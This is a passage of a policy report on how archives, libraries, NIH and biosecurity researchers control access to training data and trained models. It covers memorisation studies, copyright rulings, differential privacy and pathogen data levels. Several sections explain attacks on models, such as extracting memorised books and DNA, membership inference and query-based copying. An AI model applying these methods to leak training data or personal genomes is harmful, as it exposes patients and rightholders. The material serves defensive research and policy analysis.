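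Developers can make copying slower and more expensive by limiting how many requests each account makes, checking customers' identities, and keeping logs. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, a single account would need almost three years to collect a million answers. A thousand accounts could do it in a day, so the limit is of little use unless the developer also knows who is behind each account. Unusual patterns in the logs can reveal a copying campaign in progress, and the developer can close the accounts, but it cannot recall the answers already collected. These measures are worth having because a delay of some months matters when models improve quickly, but they protect a model less well than export review protects a book.

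These restrictions can also hinder honest research. Charnock and colleagues note that request limits may prevent evaluators using a model's public version from asking enough questions to get statistically significant results. A model's written reasoning helps evaluators tell a refusal from a lack of knowledge, but it is also particularly useful for training a rival model. If a developer can decide which evaluators to trust, it can give them higher limits and let them see more, as archives do for accredited researchers.

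## On what terms should whole collections be supplied for AI training?

The archives described so far restrict access to protect, for example, a patient's privacy, an author's copyright or a family's songs. A scanned novel from 1850 needs no such protection, because its copyright has expired and anyone may read it on the library's website. Libraries still disagree about whether an AI company should be able to collect a million such novels at once, free and without conditions.

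Much of the disagreement is about who pays. AI developers gather library material mainly with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, and the libraries bear the cost of handling the requests. In *Library and Archives 101*, a March 2026 essay from Authors Alliance, the group's director, Dave Hansen, compares the traffic at some libraries to a deliberate attack on their servers. Librarians at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill limited the number of requests, gave some regions priority and finally added a check to block browsers run by bots. The crawlers adapted each time, for instance by sending requests through home internet connections.

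### Four conditions and three ways to deliver

In Open Future's *Publishing cultural heritage in the age of AI* (2025), Paul Keller, the think tank's policy director, proposed a way to decide the terms for supplying whole collections for AI training. He wrote it for the Europeana Foundation, which runs a shared European platform for digitised heritage. Keller assumes that anything a library puts online will probably end up in training data. He therefore thinks a library can choose how AI developers get its material but has little say in whether they do.

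He distinguishes four access conditions:

- **Open:** anyone can use the material anonymously, subject only to the law and basic measures against abuse.
- **Controlled:** anyone can have access on the same published terms, with limits on volume and a log of use.
- **Conditional:** users or projects must meet published criteria, and large or commercial users may need individual approval, pay fees or report on what they do.
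- **Closed:** nothing is online, although people may be able to visit a reading room.

Keller uses "controlled" to mean something much less restrictive than the UK Data Service does. It is closer to the service's End User Licence, which anyone who registers can accept.

A library can let readers open single items on a web page, let software request items through an API, or supply a whole collection in bulk. A chatbot that looks up a source while answering a question needs an API. A company training a model usually wants bulk access.

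Keller judges the options by five principles: open access, equal access without exclusive deals, trustworthiness, support for research and education, and financial sustainability. He scores each pairing on open access, equal access and sustainability, and each cell below gives the three marks in that order. A tick means the pairing serves the principle, a tilde means it partly does, and a cross means it conflicts with the principle.

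| Delivery | Open | Controlled | Conditional | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single item | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ~ ✓ ✓ | ✗ ~ ✓ | ✗ ✗ ~ |
| API | ✓ ✓ ~ | ✓ ✓ ✓ | ~ ~ ✓ | ✗ ✗ ~ |
| Bulk | ✓ ✓ ✗ | ~ ✓ ~ | ~ ~ ✓ | ✗ ✗ ✓ |

Open access is clearly the best option for single items, and controlled access is clearly the best for APIs, where keys and quotas let a library manage its capacity without turning anyone away. No option gets three ticks for bulk access. Controlled and conditional access each get one tick and two tildes, so the marks alone are not enough to choose between them.

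Keller chooses conditional access because bulk delivery costs the most and is where the gap between a public library and its largest users is widest. Uniform terms would treat a doctoral student and a large AI company alike, and he thinks they would be almost the same as open access in practice. With conditional access, a library can charge the company and let the student in free. He seems to accept this unequal treatment because everyone can still read single items and use the API. His judgement is reasonable, but it depends on giving sustainability more weight than equal treatment.

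Under this scheme, the same novel is open as a single item, controlled when supplied through an API, and conditional as part of a million-book package. The UK Data Service grades a file by what it could reveal about someone, whereas Keller grades a delivery by its cost and who benefits. He wants the fees to help pay for digitisation and data preparation, and to subsidise free use by researchers. The scheme is not meant to prevent anyone from building a dangerous model.

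### What the law lets a library refuse

European copyright law gives libraries little power to keep their online collections out of training data. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions that permit text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Such mining includes AI training. Article 3 covers scientific research by research organisations and heritage institutions. Article 4 covers anyone, for any purpose, unless the rightholder has opted out in a machine-readable form. Both apply only to works that the user can lawfully access.

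Only the rightholder can opt a work out, and a library rarely owns the copyright in what it holds. It can pass on a publisher's opt-out, or make its own for the few works in which it holds the rights. A public-domain book has no copyright to reserve. A library could try to rely on the separate European database right, which protects a collection as a whole and might cover public-domain works. Keller advises against this because it would restrict works that are no longer under copyright.

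Opt-outs also work poorly in practice. AI developers have no widely respected standard for them, and robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to skip, was not designed for the purpose. It is also unclear how far the European rules bind companies elsewhere. Open licences do not solve these problems either. Creative Commons, which writes the best-known ones, considered a licence prohibiting AI training but dropped the idea as unenforceable, according to a report by the University of California Academic Senate.

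A library can still control the delivery of a convenient package. Keller admits that even this departs from the custom that public bodies supply public-domain material free and on equal terms, but he sees some support for it in a European Commission proposal to let public bodies treat very large companies differently.

Many libraries have already agreed to limits on bulk delivery. Google scanned about 4.5 million volumes from European collections and gave each library a copy, usually on condition that the library not supply the files in bulk to others for a set period. The period is usually 15 years, according to Open Future's *European Books Data Commons feasibility study* (2026), although a 2019 directive generally limits such exclusivity to ten. COMMUNIA's *How could the digital omnibus save public domain books from exclusive arrangements* (2026) adds that most of the contracts are secret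 and that some early ones never expire. Open Future estimates that a ten-year limit would free at least 2 million volumes, and it expects Google to offer new terms. The contracts show why Keller insists on equal access as well as fees. Google paid for the scanning, the kind of contribution he wants, but other developers have had to wait.

### Three collections and their terms

Institutional Books is a collection of 983,000 public-domain books from the Institutional Data Initiative at Harvard. Anyone who accepts the terms can download it from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, so this report classes it as a licensed download. The terms allow only non-commercial use, and the initiative has invited companies to negotiate separate terms that include payment. Users may not share the collection further. This ban is meant to make large users deal with the initiative directly,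 though any licence that bans sharing raises the question of how well the ban holds once people have copies.

Keller cites Institutional Books as a sign that libraries can require bulk users to contribute. The example shows that an institution can ask for contributions, but it is weaker evidence that companies will pay, because he gives no figures for what they have paid.

Wikimedia Enterprise provides better financial evidence. Through this service, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sells large users a fast, well-structured feed of its content. Hansen names Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity among the customers, and reports that crawlers had raised Wikipedia's bandwidth costs by roughly 50 per cent since 2024. The foundation's principle is "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not". The service made a net contribution to the foundation's budget for the first time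 in the financial year 2024–25.

Libraries may find it hard to repeat this, because a work such as an 1850 novel does not change. People edit Wikipedia all the time, so a company that wants current articles has a reason to keep paying, even though anyone can download complete copies for free. Keller points out that developers usually collect training data once and reuse it, while deployed systems may return to the same source repeatedly. That suggests libraries could earn a steadier income from API access than from bulk copies, although his scheme puts the fees on bulk copies.

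At the National Library of the Netherlands (KB), the limit comes instead from what publishers permit. In his essay, Hansen originally accused the library of closing its main digital collections to commercial AI training while giving the same material to GPT-NL, a government-backed Dutch language model. Steven Claeyssens, the library's curator of digital collections, corrected him in an online discussion, Padilla's *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests* (2026). The library offers its public-domain material to commercial developers and GPT-NL alike. It withholds newspapers and other works still in copyright from both, because publishers let it put them online for private use and research but not for AI training.

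Claeyssens also saw signs that large commercial developers had crawled some of the copyrighted material anyway. GPT-NL asked what it was allowed to use, so it ended up with less. He worried that if others kept breaking the arrangement's terms, publishers might withdraw and ordinary readers would lose access to the newspapers too.

### Hansen's objection and Keller's reply

Hansen mainly criticizes *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* by Lo (2026), which is stricter than Keller's document. Its basic rule is "No access without control". It requires developers to be able to trace a trained model's answers back to particular archival items, and it lets the archive order the destruction of a model it has come to object to. Hansen replies that current methods can only estimate how much a training document influenced an answer. He argues that the archive should call the tracing requirement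 a ban, since nobody can meet it.

His wider objection also applies to Keller. Libraries have traditionally avoided sorting readers by purpose. To exclude commercial users, a library would have to identify every user and pay to pursue those who break the rules. The restrictions would deter careful academics but not bad actors. Companies with legal departments could negotiate access more easily than small organisations. Charging also gives a library a reason to close material it now publishes freely, since free material has no bargaining value.

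Hansen accepts restrictions on particular records that could harm someone, as well as technical limits on traffic. For large users he recommends a service like Wikimedia Enterprise, which helps pay for the servers by offering more access rather than less.

Keller answered on 27 April 2026 in Open Future's *Beyond Control and Compensation*. He argued that a bulk dataset is a new service, which libraries build at considerable cost because AI companies want it, so putting conditions on it takes nothing away from existing readers. He also thought Hansen relied too heavily on library history, because libraries had never before faced a few of the world's richest companies extracting value from their collections on an industrial scale. He argued that in these conditions, a rule of equal treatment that worked well for individual readers could turn decades of public investment into a free input for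 private products.

But he gave up the distinction between commercial and non-commercial use, which he now called unworkable. He argued that a library should instead consider an organisation's size and resources. It should publish standard terms rather than negotiate case by case, and give free access automatically to research institutions, civil society groups and open-source projects. Large companies should pay enough to sustain the service and the digitisation behind it. These changes are also a criticism of Institutional Books, which depends on both the commercial distinction and individual negotiation.

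Keller was less convincing about small users. Another critic, Farzaneh Badii, had given the example of Marwa, an imaginary researcher with few resources, whom conditional access would exclude. Keller replied that anyone who really needs bulk data must have the engineers, computers and institutional backing to deal with conditions. Yet a historian who wants to trace a word through a million books needs the whole collection but little equipment beyond a large hard drive. The free tier would help her if she worked at a university, but as an independent researcher she might not fit any of its categories.

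The two men are closer than the titles of their papers suggest, since both recommend Wikimedia Enterprise. Their main remaining difference is whether a library may charge for the bulk copy itself, or only for a better service alongside a free one. Keller's case for charging is good where a library has to build and maintain something it would not otherwise need, but weaker where the files already exist and delivery costs little.

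Keller's size test would be a poor guide to releasing model weights. It would give free access to a small group with bad intentions if the group looked like an open-source project, and it would charge a large company with good safeguards. The test is less risky for old novels, where the worst result is that someone avoids a fee.

### What libraries have done since

European heritage organisations have taken up Keller's idea in principle. Europeana's June 2026 position paper, *The case for Public AI*, draws on discussions with more than 400 heritage professionals. It keeps openness as the default where that serves the public, but allows extra conditions where large-scale AI use raises concerns about credit, transparency or cost. Creative Commons is more cautious. Its *Open Heritage Companion* (2026) lists Keller's paper as a resource but treats free and unrestricted copies of public-domain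 works as a core principle.

The European Books Data Commons is a proposed service that would process public-domain books from many libraries into datasets for AI developers and researchers. Open Future carried out the feasibility study for the Dutch national library and the Europeana Foundation, and consulted eight libraries. Several wanted conditions, such as a limit on commercial use or a share of revenue, while others would take part only if there were no conditions.

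The study sorted the proposed conditions by how easily the project could enforce them. A contract could require registration and a statement of purpose, and could limit commercial use. A guarantee of revenue or a ban on passing the data on would need stronger enforcement, such as a supervised system on the project's own premises, which would be expensive and serve only a few libraries.

Open Future therefore recommended starting with bulk datasets that anyone can download without restriction. Conditional access became an optional later phase, to be built only if libraries with large collections commit to using it. The study also warned from experience that heritage projects often build features to meet their partners' conditions, but nobody uses them. Open Future also published Keller's model, however, in which he gave the pairing of open access and bulk supply a cross for sustainability.

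The study estimates that the service would cost well under €1 million a year to run, with four or five staff and up to 3 million volumes. Converting the page images into better text would be a one-time cost of between €241,000 and €2.4 million, though publicly funded computing centres might do it in exchange for the data. Open Future's *Outline for a European Books Data Commons* suggested in November 2025 that commercial developers might help with the running costs. The later study proposes relying mainly on membership contributions and sponsored resources. Its estimate leaves out the original scanning, which Keller also wants large users to support, but it makes the cost of bulk delivery look manageable without restricting access.

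Mistral, a French AI developer and a possible customer for such collections, has asked European policymakers for a central repository of public-domain works with unrestricted access.

American research libraries have been stricter, but about different material. In April 2026 twelve university libraries joined a one-year voluntary agreement that covers unique holdings such as letters, photographs and oral histories, but not widely held published works. According to UVA Library's *Joining Forces*, members start from a presumption against broad commercial training where they cannot realistically keep control or trace the sources. They prefer systems that look up a document and cite it. They share an anonymised record of the requests they receive, but each library makes its own decisions.

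The agreement, the *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026), calls training "a disposition decision, not an access decision". Disposition is the archivists' term for what finally happens to records, such as transfer or destruction. The signatories thus treat training as closer to giving a letter away than to lending it. Their main reasons are that training could damage donors' trust and break the link between a fact and its source, and a fee would restore neither.

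These responses suggest that old published books are moving towards open bulk access and unpublished archives towards refusal or supervised use, but this division is far from settled. Vautour (2026) reports in *Northeastern Library, Partners Receive Grant to Deliver AI-Enabled Access to Digital Books* that Authors Alliance is itself a partner in HathiTrust's new grant-funded project, which is limited to noncommercial use, probably because of copyright. In July 2026 the Conference of European National Librarians was still surveying its members for a white paper on the subject, according to its *Text Datasets and AI Models* (2026).

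### What AI developers disclose about their own data

AI companies seldom publish their training corpora, and some of the most specific information about those corpora has come out against the companies' wishes. A court case made public an Anthropic planning document from October 2024. It rated books as the most valuable kind of written training data and described a programme of buying and scanning used books. According to Open Future, about 90 per cent of the purchases were English-language fiction, which was the cheapest to find in bulk.

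Internal documents also revealed that OpenAI had put texts it digitised at Oxford's Bodleian Library into its training set, The News International's *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (2026) reported, citing The Guardian. OpenAI had digitised the texts under a partnership announced in 2025. Under the American agreement, members would treat digitisation and AI training as two separate deals.

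Companies have commercial reasons to keep their training data secret. A good corpus is expensive, and a list of its contents could help competitors and bring lawsuits. Licensed text alone can cost a great deal. Waibel and Hansen's *AI and the struggle for control over research* reports that the academic publisher Taylor & Francis expected to earn $75 million from AI licensing in one year, and Wiley $44 million.

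The European Union's AI Act requires limited disclosure. Developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, must publish a summary of their training content. The duty took effect for new models in August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main types of data, the names of large public datasets and, for scraped material, the web domains that supplied the most. Developers must also have a policy for respecting opt-outs under Article 4.

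The template does not require a list of individual works. A library might learn from a summary that a developer had scraped its website, but not which books the developer took. The summary may be enough to start a conversation about costs or copyright, but it gives outsiders no access to the corpus itself.

A few groups publish whole corpora and have had to decide how to handle objections. The BigCode project released The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code, with a search tool that lets programmers find their own work and ask for its removal. The project then issues a new version, and users agree to switch to it. The Allen Institute for AI provides a form for people who find personal information in its Dolma corpus.

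Such procedures change only the maintainers' copy and rely on everyone else to make the same changes to theirs. They also conflict with researchers' need to keep old versions available so that others can repeat their experiments. For that reason, the European Books Data Commons plans to give each version of its datasets a permanent identifier. It can do so fairly safely because its books are out of copyright and most of the people in them are long dead.

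Books3 was a dataset of nearly 200,000 mostly copyrighted books. A Danish anti-piracy group had it taken offline in 2023, but by then people had already made copies, and Meta had trained its first Llama model on it.

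## Does a model inherit the restrictions on its training data?

Taking Books3 offline did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs the genetic database dbGaP, applies a stricter rule to its own data. NIH's March 2025 notice, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, classified generative models trained on controlled human genomic data, including their parameters (weights), as "Data Derivatives".

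Researchers who obtain such data, whom NIH calls Approved Users, agree not to share the data or anything derived from them with people outside the approved request. Under the notice, they may therefore share a model only with collaborators who are also Approved Users. When the project closes, they must destroy the data and may not keep the model. They may train models if NIH approves the use, and they may renew an expiring project to keep using a model.

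The UK Data Service's basic licence also requires users to destroy derived datasets, but it leaves open whether a trained model is one. NIH settled that question for its own data because a model might disclose the genomes it was trained on. Its rule nevertheless covers any model trained on controlled data, even one that retains nothing about any patient. NIH also set no minimum share of controlled data, so a single controlled dataset could restrict a model trained mostly on public sequences.

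### A temporary pause that has lasted

Two months later, NIH described the rule as a temporary pause in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). It asked the public how serious the risk of leakage was and which technologies could reduce it while still letting researchers share their models. Replies were due by 16 July 2025. The agency has since posted them, according to NIH's *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*, but it does not seem to have issued the guidance it promised.

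In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a wider policy on which human data need controlled access. The draft lists eleven types, including genomic data, health records and images of the face, but does not mention AI models. For anything not on the list, institutions would consider whether an agreement limits later use, whether the material is sensitive and whether someone could identify the people in it. A model trained under the existing data agreement would probably stay controlled simply because that agreement limits later use.

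The draft also defines controlled access. A repository must review each request in advance and confirm the requester's identity. NIH does not count registration alone as controlled access, so a model behind a sign-up page, the usual form of licensed download for AI, would not qualify.

In its *Response to RFI NOT-OD-26-023* (2026), the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which represents more than 6,000 specialists in health data, asked NIH to clarify whether AI work in secure environments would satisfy the policy. It asked the same about federated analysis, in which the computation is run where the data is held, as in OpenSAFELY. Comments closed in March 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes with entries up to mid-November, still describes the draft as under consideration. Researchers have therefore worked under the "temporary" rule for about twenty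 months.

### Statistics that may leave

HathiTrust's rules start from the opposite principle, that facts and statistics drawn from a restricted book may be shared even if the book may not. The HathiTrust Research Center allowed researchers to export word counts, lists of names, short word sequences and topic models. A machine-learning program produces a topic model by finding words that tend to occur together. One topic in the Center's examples includes "feet", "strata", "beds" and "rocks", presumably from books on geology. The Center therefore did not confine a topic model to the Data Capsule just because a program had learned it from books in copyright.

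Exports had to meet two conditions that matter for model weights. They had to be human-readable, and the centre had to know of no easy way to process them to rebuild a substantial portion of any one volume.

The first condition exists so that a reviewer can see what is leaving. Printing a model's weights as a long list of numbers in plain text would technically meet it but defeat its purpose, because a reviewer who read a billion such numbers would learn nothing about which novels they came from. Whether weights meet the second condition depends on the model. A small model that had learned only general patterns of English would pass, while one that could recite whole chapters would not. The policy does not mention neural network weights, so these conclusions extend its logic and are not the centre's own.

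NIH's history shows that statistics are not always safe either. Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, recall an earlier finding that researchers could detect a person who had contributed as little as 0.1 per cent of the DNA in a pooled sample, partly by using published summary statistics. NIH responded by restricting public access to such summaries. Its 2025 draft, however, gives genomic summary results as an example of data that typically should not need controls. NIH has thus moved the same kind of derived data between tiers as its view of the risk changed, and it could do the same for weights if it knew how much they reveal.

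### How researchers measure what a model remembers

The usual test for memorisation is to give the model the first part of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the rest. A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so a single attempt proves little. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) therefore calculates the probability that a model will continue a passage word for word, by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive token.

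If that product is *p*, the chance of getting the passage at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A passage with a *p* of one in 1,000 would probably look safe after a few attempts, but 1,000 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of producing it. Researchers who can see the model's probabilities, as they can with an open-weight model, can calculate *p* without making all those attempts.

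The study applied this test to 200 books from Books3. Even the largest models had memorised little of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. An average over all the books would obscure these cases, and a low average would not help a writer whose book was memorised.

Exact matching also misses passages that the model reproduces with one word changed, so a developer that reported only exact matches would understate the problem. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) adds up the probabilities of versions that differ from the original by up to five small edits. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the probability of an exact copy was zero under the test's settings, but the probability of a close copy was 86 per cent.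 The larger versions of Llama 2 generally memorised more. They had memorised much of *Gatsby*, but only the largest version had memorised more than a little of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*.

Leaks of training data are more serious when the data are genomes, because people cannot change their genome as they would a password, and their relatives share much of it. A few hundred genetic variants are enough to identify most people. Nemecek and colleagues tested whether models trained on DNA, written as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, memorise it as language models memorise text. They generated 100 random sequences of 64 letters, called canaries, and planted each one between 1 and 20 times in a set of 1,000 training sequences. After training the model further on this set, they gave it the start of each canary and searched for the most likely endings.

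The largest model the researchers tested, the seven-billion-parameter Evo, reproduced every canary when the surrounding DNA came from real organisms, including those that appeared only once in its training data. It did so even though the researchers had trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original weights unchanged, which might be expected to limit memorisation. A much smaller model reproduced about a tenth of the canaries that appeared once and nearly all of those that appeared 20 times, so removing duplicates might greatly reduce memorisation in some models but hardly reduce it in Evo.

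A third model, DNABERT-2, returned only 12 to 15 per cent of the canaries, but it assigned them much higher probabilities than new DNA, which shows that it had retained something about them. Nemecek and colleagues also tried membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a sequence tests whether it was in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored between 0.70 and 0.79 across all the models and datasets. This could be harmful in medicine, because if everyone in a dataset has the same illness, knowing that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis. Failure to extract a genome is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to share.

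These were artificial conditions, with a tiny training set and sequences designed for the test. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, attacked a finished model, Evo 2 7B, and looked for DNA from its original training data. They gave it short stretches of DNA from viruses that infect bacteria and from plasmids, small loops of DNA found mostly in bacteria. For each stretch, they asked for up to 30 continuations of 5,000 letters. If at least eight were nearly identical, they treated that group as possibly memorized, because they expected newly invented sequences to vary.

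The attack produced 888 such groups, and 85 of them matched at least 500 letters of the training data. The longest match was the full 5,000 letters. After removing repetitive DNA and anything that matched more than one record, Mao and colleagues had 22 cases left. Related organisms share DNA, so some of these matches might reflect shared ancestry rather than memorization. When they excluded cases with a very close relative in the collection that supplied the prompts, 11 remained, and a stricter screen left four.

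That is a small yield for an attack with a target of about 2.7 million continuations, and none of the DNA was human. There is strong evidence that models can memorise DNA, but still little evidence that an outsider could extract a patient's genome from a released model. However, the attack requires only the model's outputs, so hosted access would not prevent it.

### Two courts on whether weights contain copies

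Within a week of each other in November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions on whether a model contains the works it was trained on.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had produced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. The Regional Court in Munich disagreed. It held that the weights contained the lyrics in a form that could be made readable again, and that this counted as a copy under copyright law even though the model held them only as probabilities. The court also refused to apply the exception for text and data mining, which permits copies for analysis, because it did not regard lasting copies inside a model as analysis.

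Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. English law defines such a copy as an article whose making infringed copyright, or would have infringed it if the article had been made in Britain. Getty argued that the model met this definition because training it had involved copying Getty's photographs, though it did not contend that the weights stored them.

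The High Court rejected that argument. The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a file could be an infringing copy, but only if it had contained a copy at some point. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained one.

Getty's argument resembles NIH's rule, since both would restrict a model because of the data used to train it. The High Court rejected this approach in copyright, and the Munich court did not need it because the model had reproduced the lyrics. Both courts looked at what the models contained, and much of the difference between their results comes from the evidence in front of them. GEMA could show recognisable lyrics, while Getty's case did not depend on showing that the model contained any photograph. It is less clear whether the English judge would have found a copy in a model that could reproduce one of Getty's photographs on request.

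Neither ruling settles the law. The Munich judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it, and in December 2025 the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

If other courts follow Munich, the consequences will be greatest for open-weight models. A company that hosts a model can filter lyrics out of its answers, although on the court's reasoning the copy in the weights would remain. A company that publishes the weights would also be handing the copy to everyone who downloads them. (Whether the weights have a copyright of their own is a different question, which affects the licence a developer can attach to them.)

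### A hospital group with a model to keep

Suppose a group of hospitals borrows 20,000 genomes from NIH under controlled access. It uses them to adapt a generative model that helps doctors judge whether an unusual genetic variant is likely to cause heart disease. The project is about to close, and other hospitals want to use the model. The group might delete it, keep it in a secure environment, or train a version that is safer to release.

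The current rule requires the group to delete the model if the project closes. This protects the patients well, provided that every collaborator deletes their copy too. The group could keep its program and publish its findings, but nobody could check those findings against the model, and another team that wanted the model would have to apply for the same genomes and pay for the training again. That is a large loss if the model has memorised nothing. Deleting a table of borrowed survey data loses much less, because the archive still has the original.

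The model remains useful in a secure environment, but the rule still applies to the group. The group would have to keep renewing the project, and only Approved Users could work with the weights themselves. It would be safest to ask NIH before letting other hospitals even send questions to the model.

NIH already allows limited use of a similar service, the TOPMed imputation server. Genetic tests often read only some positions in a person's DNA, and the server estimates the rest by comparing the person with a reference panel of full genomes. Users upload their data and receive encrypted results but never get the panel, and the server deletes the data after seven days. The 2025 draft asks whether Approved Users should be able to run their own servers, provided they protect the panel against attacks and NIH or another federal agency funds or operates the server. A hosted model could follow the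 same pattern, although the draft does not propose this.

The hospitals would also have to monitor the model's answers. Mao and colleagues aimed for roughly 32,000 continuations for every match of 500 letters or more. At that rate, a user limited to 1,000 requests a day would need about a month to get one match. Withholding the model's probabilities would also make membership inference harder. An attacker who already had part of a patient's genome might do better than this estimate. Like the Data Capsule, the service would depend on continued funding.

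For the version to be released, the group could use differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. At each step, the software works out how each patient's data would change the weights, caps the size of that change and adds random noise to the total. Formally, take two training sets, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one patient's data, and any set *S* of models that the training might produce. The training is differentially private if

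Pr[training on *D* gives a model in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on *D′* gives a model in *S*] + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and ε sets the strength of the guarantee. With an ε of 1, including a patient in the data can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, leaving δ aside. With an ε of 8, the limit rises to nearly 3,000 times, which is a very weak formal guarantee. A developer who advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε has therefore told patients little about how strong the guarantee is.

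Unlike the other two choices, this one puts the protection in the weights themselves. The protection still holds after a stranger has downloaded the model, and it holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Nemecek and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which this method was the only defence tested that gave a formal guarantee against memorisation.

The guarantee is weaker for families, because if four close relatives are in the data, an ε of 1 for each becomes an ε of 4 for the family, and the factor rises from 2.7 to about 55. Relatives who never gave DNA are partly exposed too. The software must also treat everything from one patient as a unit, because protecting each stretch of DNA separately would leave the patient much more exposed.

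Limiting each patient's influence on the model would also make it less accurate, especially for variants that only two or three patients carry, which are the ones the doctors want help with. A model that predicts the effects of common variants would lose less accuracy. NIH's notice also makes no exception for differential privacy, so for now the group could not release even a well-protected version without the agency's written approval.

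For the heart model, the best of the three options is to renew the project and keep the weights in a secure environment, as long as someone will pay for it. If the money runs out, the weights should be deleted. A differentially private release makes more sense for a model of common variants, and NIH could reasonably permit one if the developer first published its ε, accounted for relatives and let outsiders try to extract the training data.

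## Can the dangerous part be closed while the rest stays open?

Differential privacy protects the patients in a training set, but some data are dangerous even if they identify nobody. A table of the mutations that make a virus spread more easily could help someone design a worse one. If an archivist found such a table among a scientist's papers, she could black it out or close its folder and lend the rest of the box. Biosecurity researchers have proposed treating training data similarly, and AI developers have tried several ways of removing dangerous abilities from models.

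### Five levels for pathogen data

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues divide biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026). Several of them also described the scheme in *Science* in February 2026. The scheme follows a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar, the 1975 meeting where geneticists discussed safety rules for their own experiments. More than 100 researchers at the anniversary conference endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI, such as developing biological weapons.

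The levels depend on what a model could learn from the data, and each one keeps the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Condition of access | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of particular concern (the vast majority of biological data) | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access | Logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
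| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species or escape detection | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause illness and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of the use | Secure environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Pre-screening | Facial recognition, records of where data came from |

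A researcher who wanted BDL-3 data would log in with a hardware key, get approval for the particular use and work in a secure environment. The system might also contain decoys, such as a record of a protein that could not exist, and raise an alarm if anyone opened one. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that decoys need careful design to keep them out of honest research.

Bloomfield and colleagues cite OpenSAFELY as a model for the secure environment and organise its rules around the Five Safes. Staff would check results for dangerous biological content as well as personal information, and nobody could take the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data out of the environment. NIH has a similar rule for models trained on human genomes, but it worries about what a model might reveal about patients. Training a large model takes far more computing power than producing OpenSAFELY's statistics,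 so they want Congress to fund a platform that small laboratories could use.

The upper levels mainly cover functional data, which connect a virus's genes to what the virus does, such as how well it infects human cells. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) identifies the need for this kind of data as a current barrier to more capable models. The barrier may not last. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, and say they would have to revise the levels if such models generalised well enough. Plain sequences would then probably belong in a higher level, although many are already public.

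The scheme is aimed mainly at specialised biological models. Jassi Pannu, one of its designers, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that her concern was not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

### New data only, with a right of appeal

The controls would apply only to newly created data, so data that is already public would stay public. Scientists would classify a dataset before collecting it, much as a depositor at the UK Data Service selects an access tier on a form. A committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body.

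Bloomfield and colleagues based these safeguards partly on NIH's record with human genetic data. NIH committees can take months to consider a request, some scientists find their decisions arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. NIH also funds much of the research it oversees, and its biosafety guidelines bind only institutions that accept its grants. The proposal therefore calls for an independent Pathogen Data Board, with rules that also cover private companies.

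The board's rules would name the virus families, kinds of data and quantities that belong in each level, leaving little to local judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise current American policy for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated". Yet they use the same phrase to define BDL-1 to BDL-4, and they admit that much work remains before anyone could apply the levels objectively. They also accept that the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

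### The COVID-19 objection

A University of Virginia academic tested the scheme against the events of early 2020 in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this work produced functional data on a virus that infects people, so the data might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

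Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem. They propose lifting the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, and in *Science* they suggest that expert panels could make such exceptions. But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would become. A panel would have had to decide with little evidence, and it might not yet have convened.

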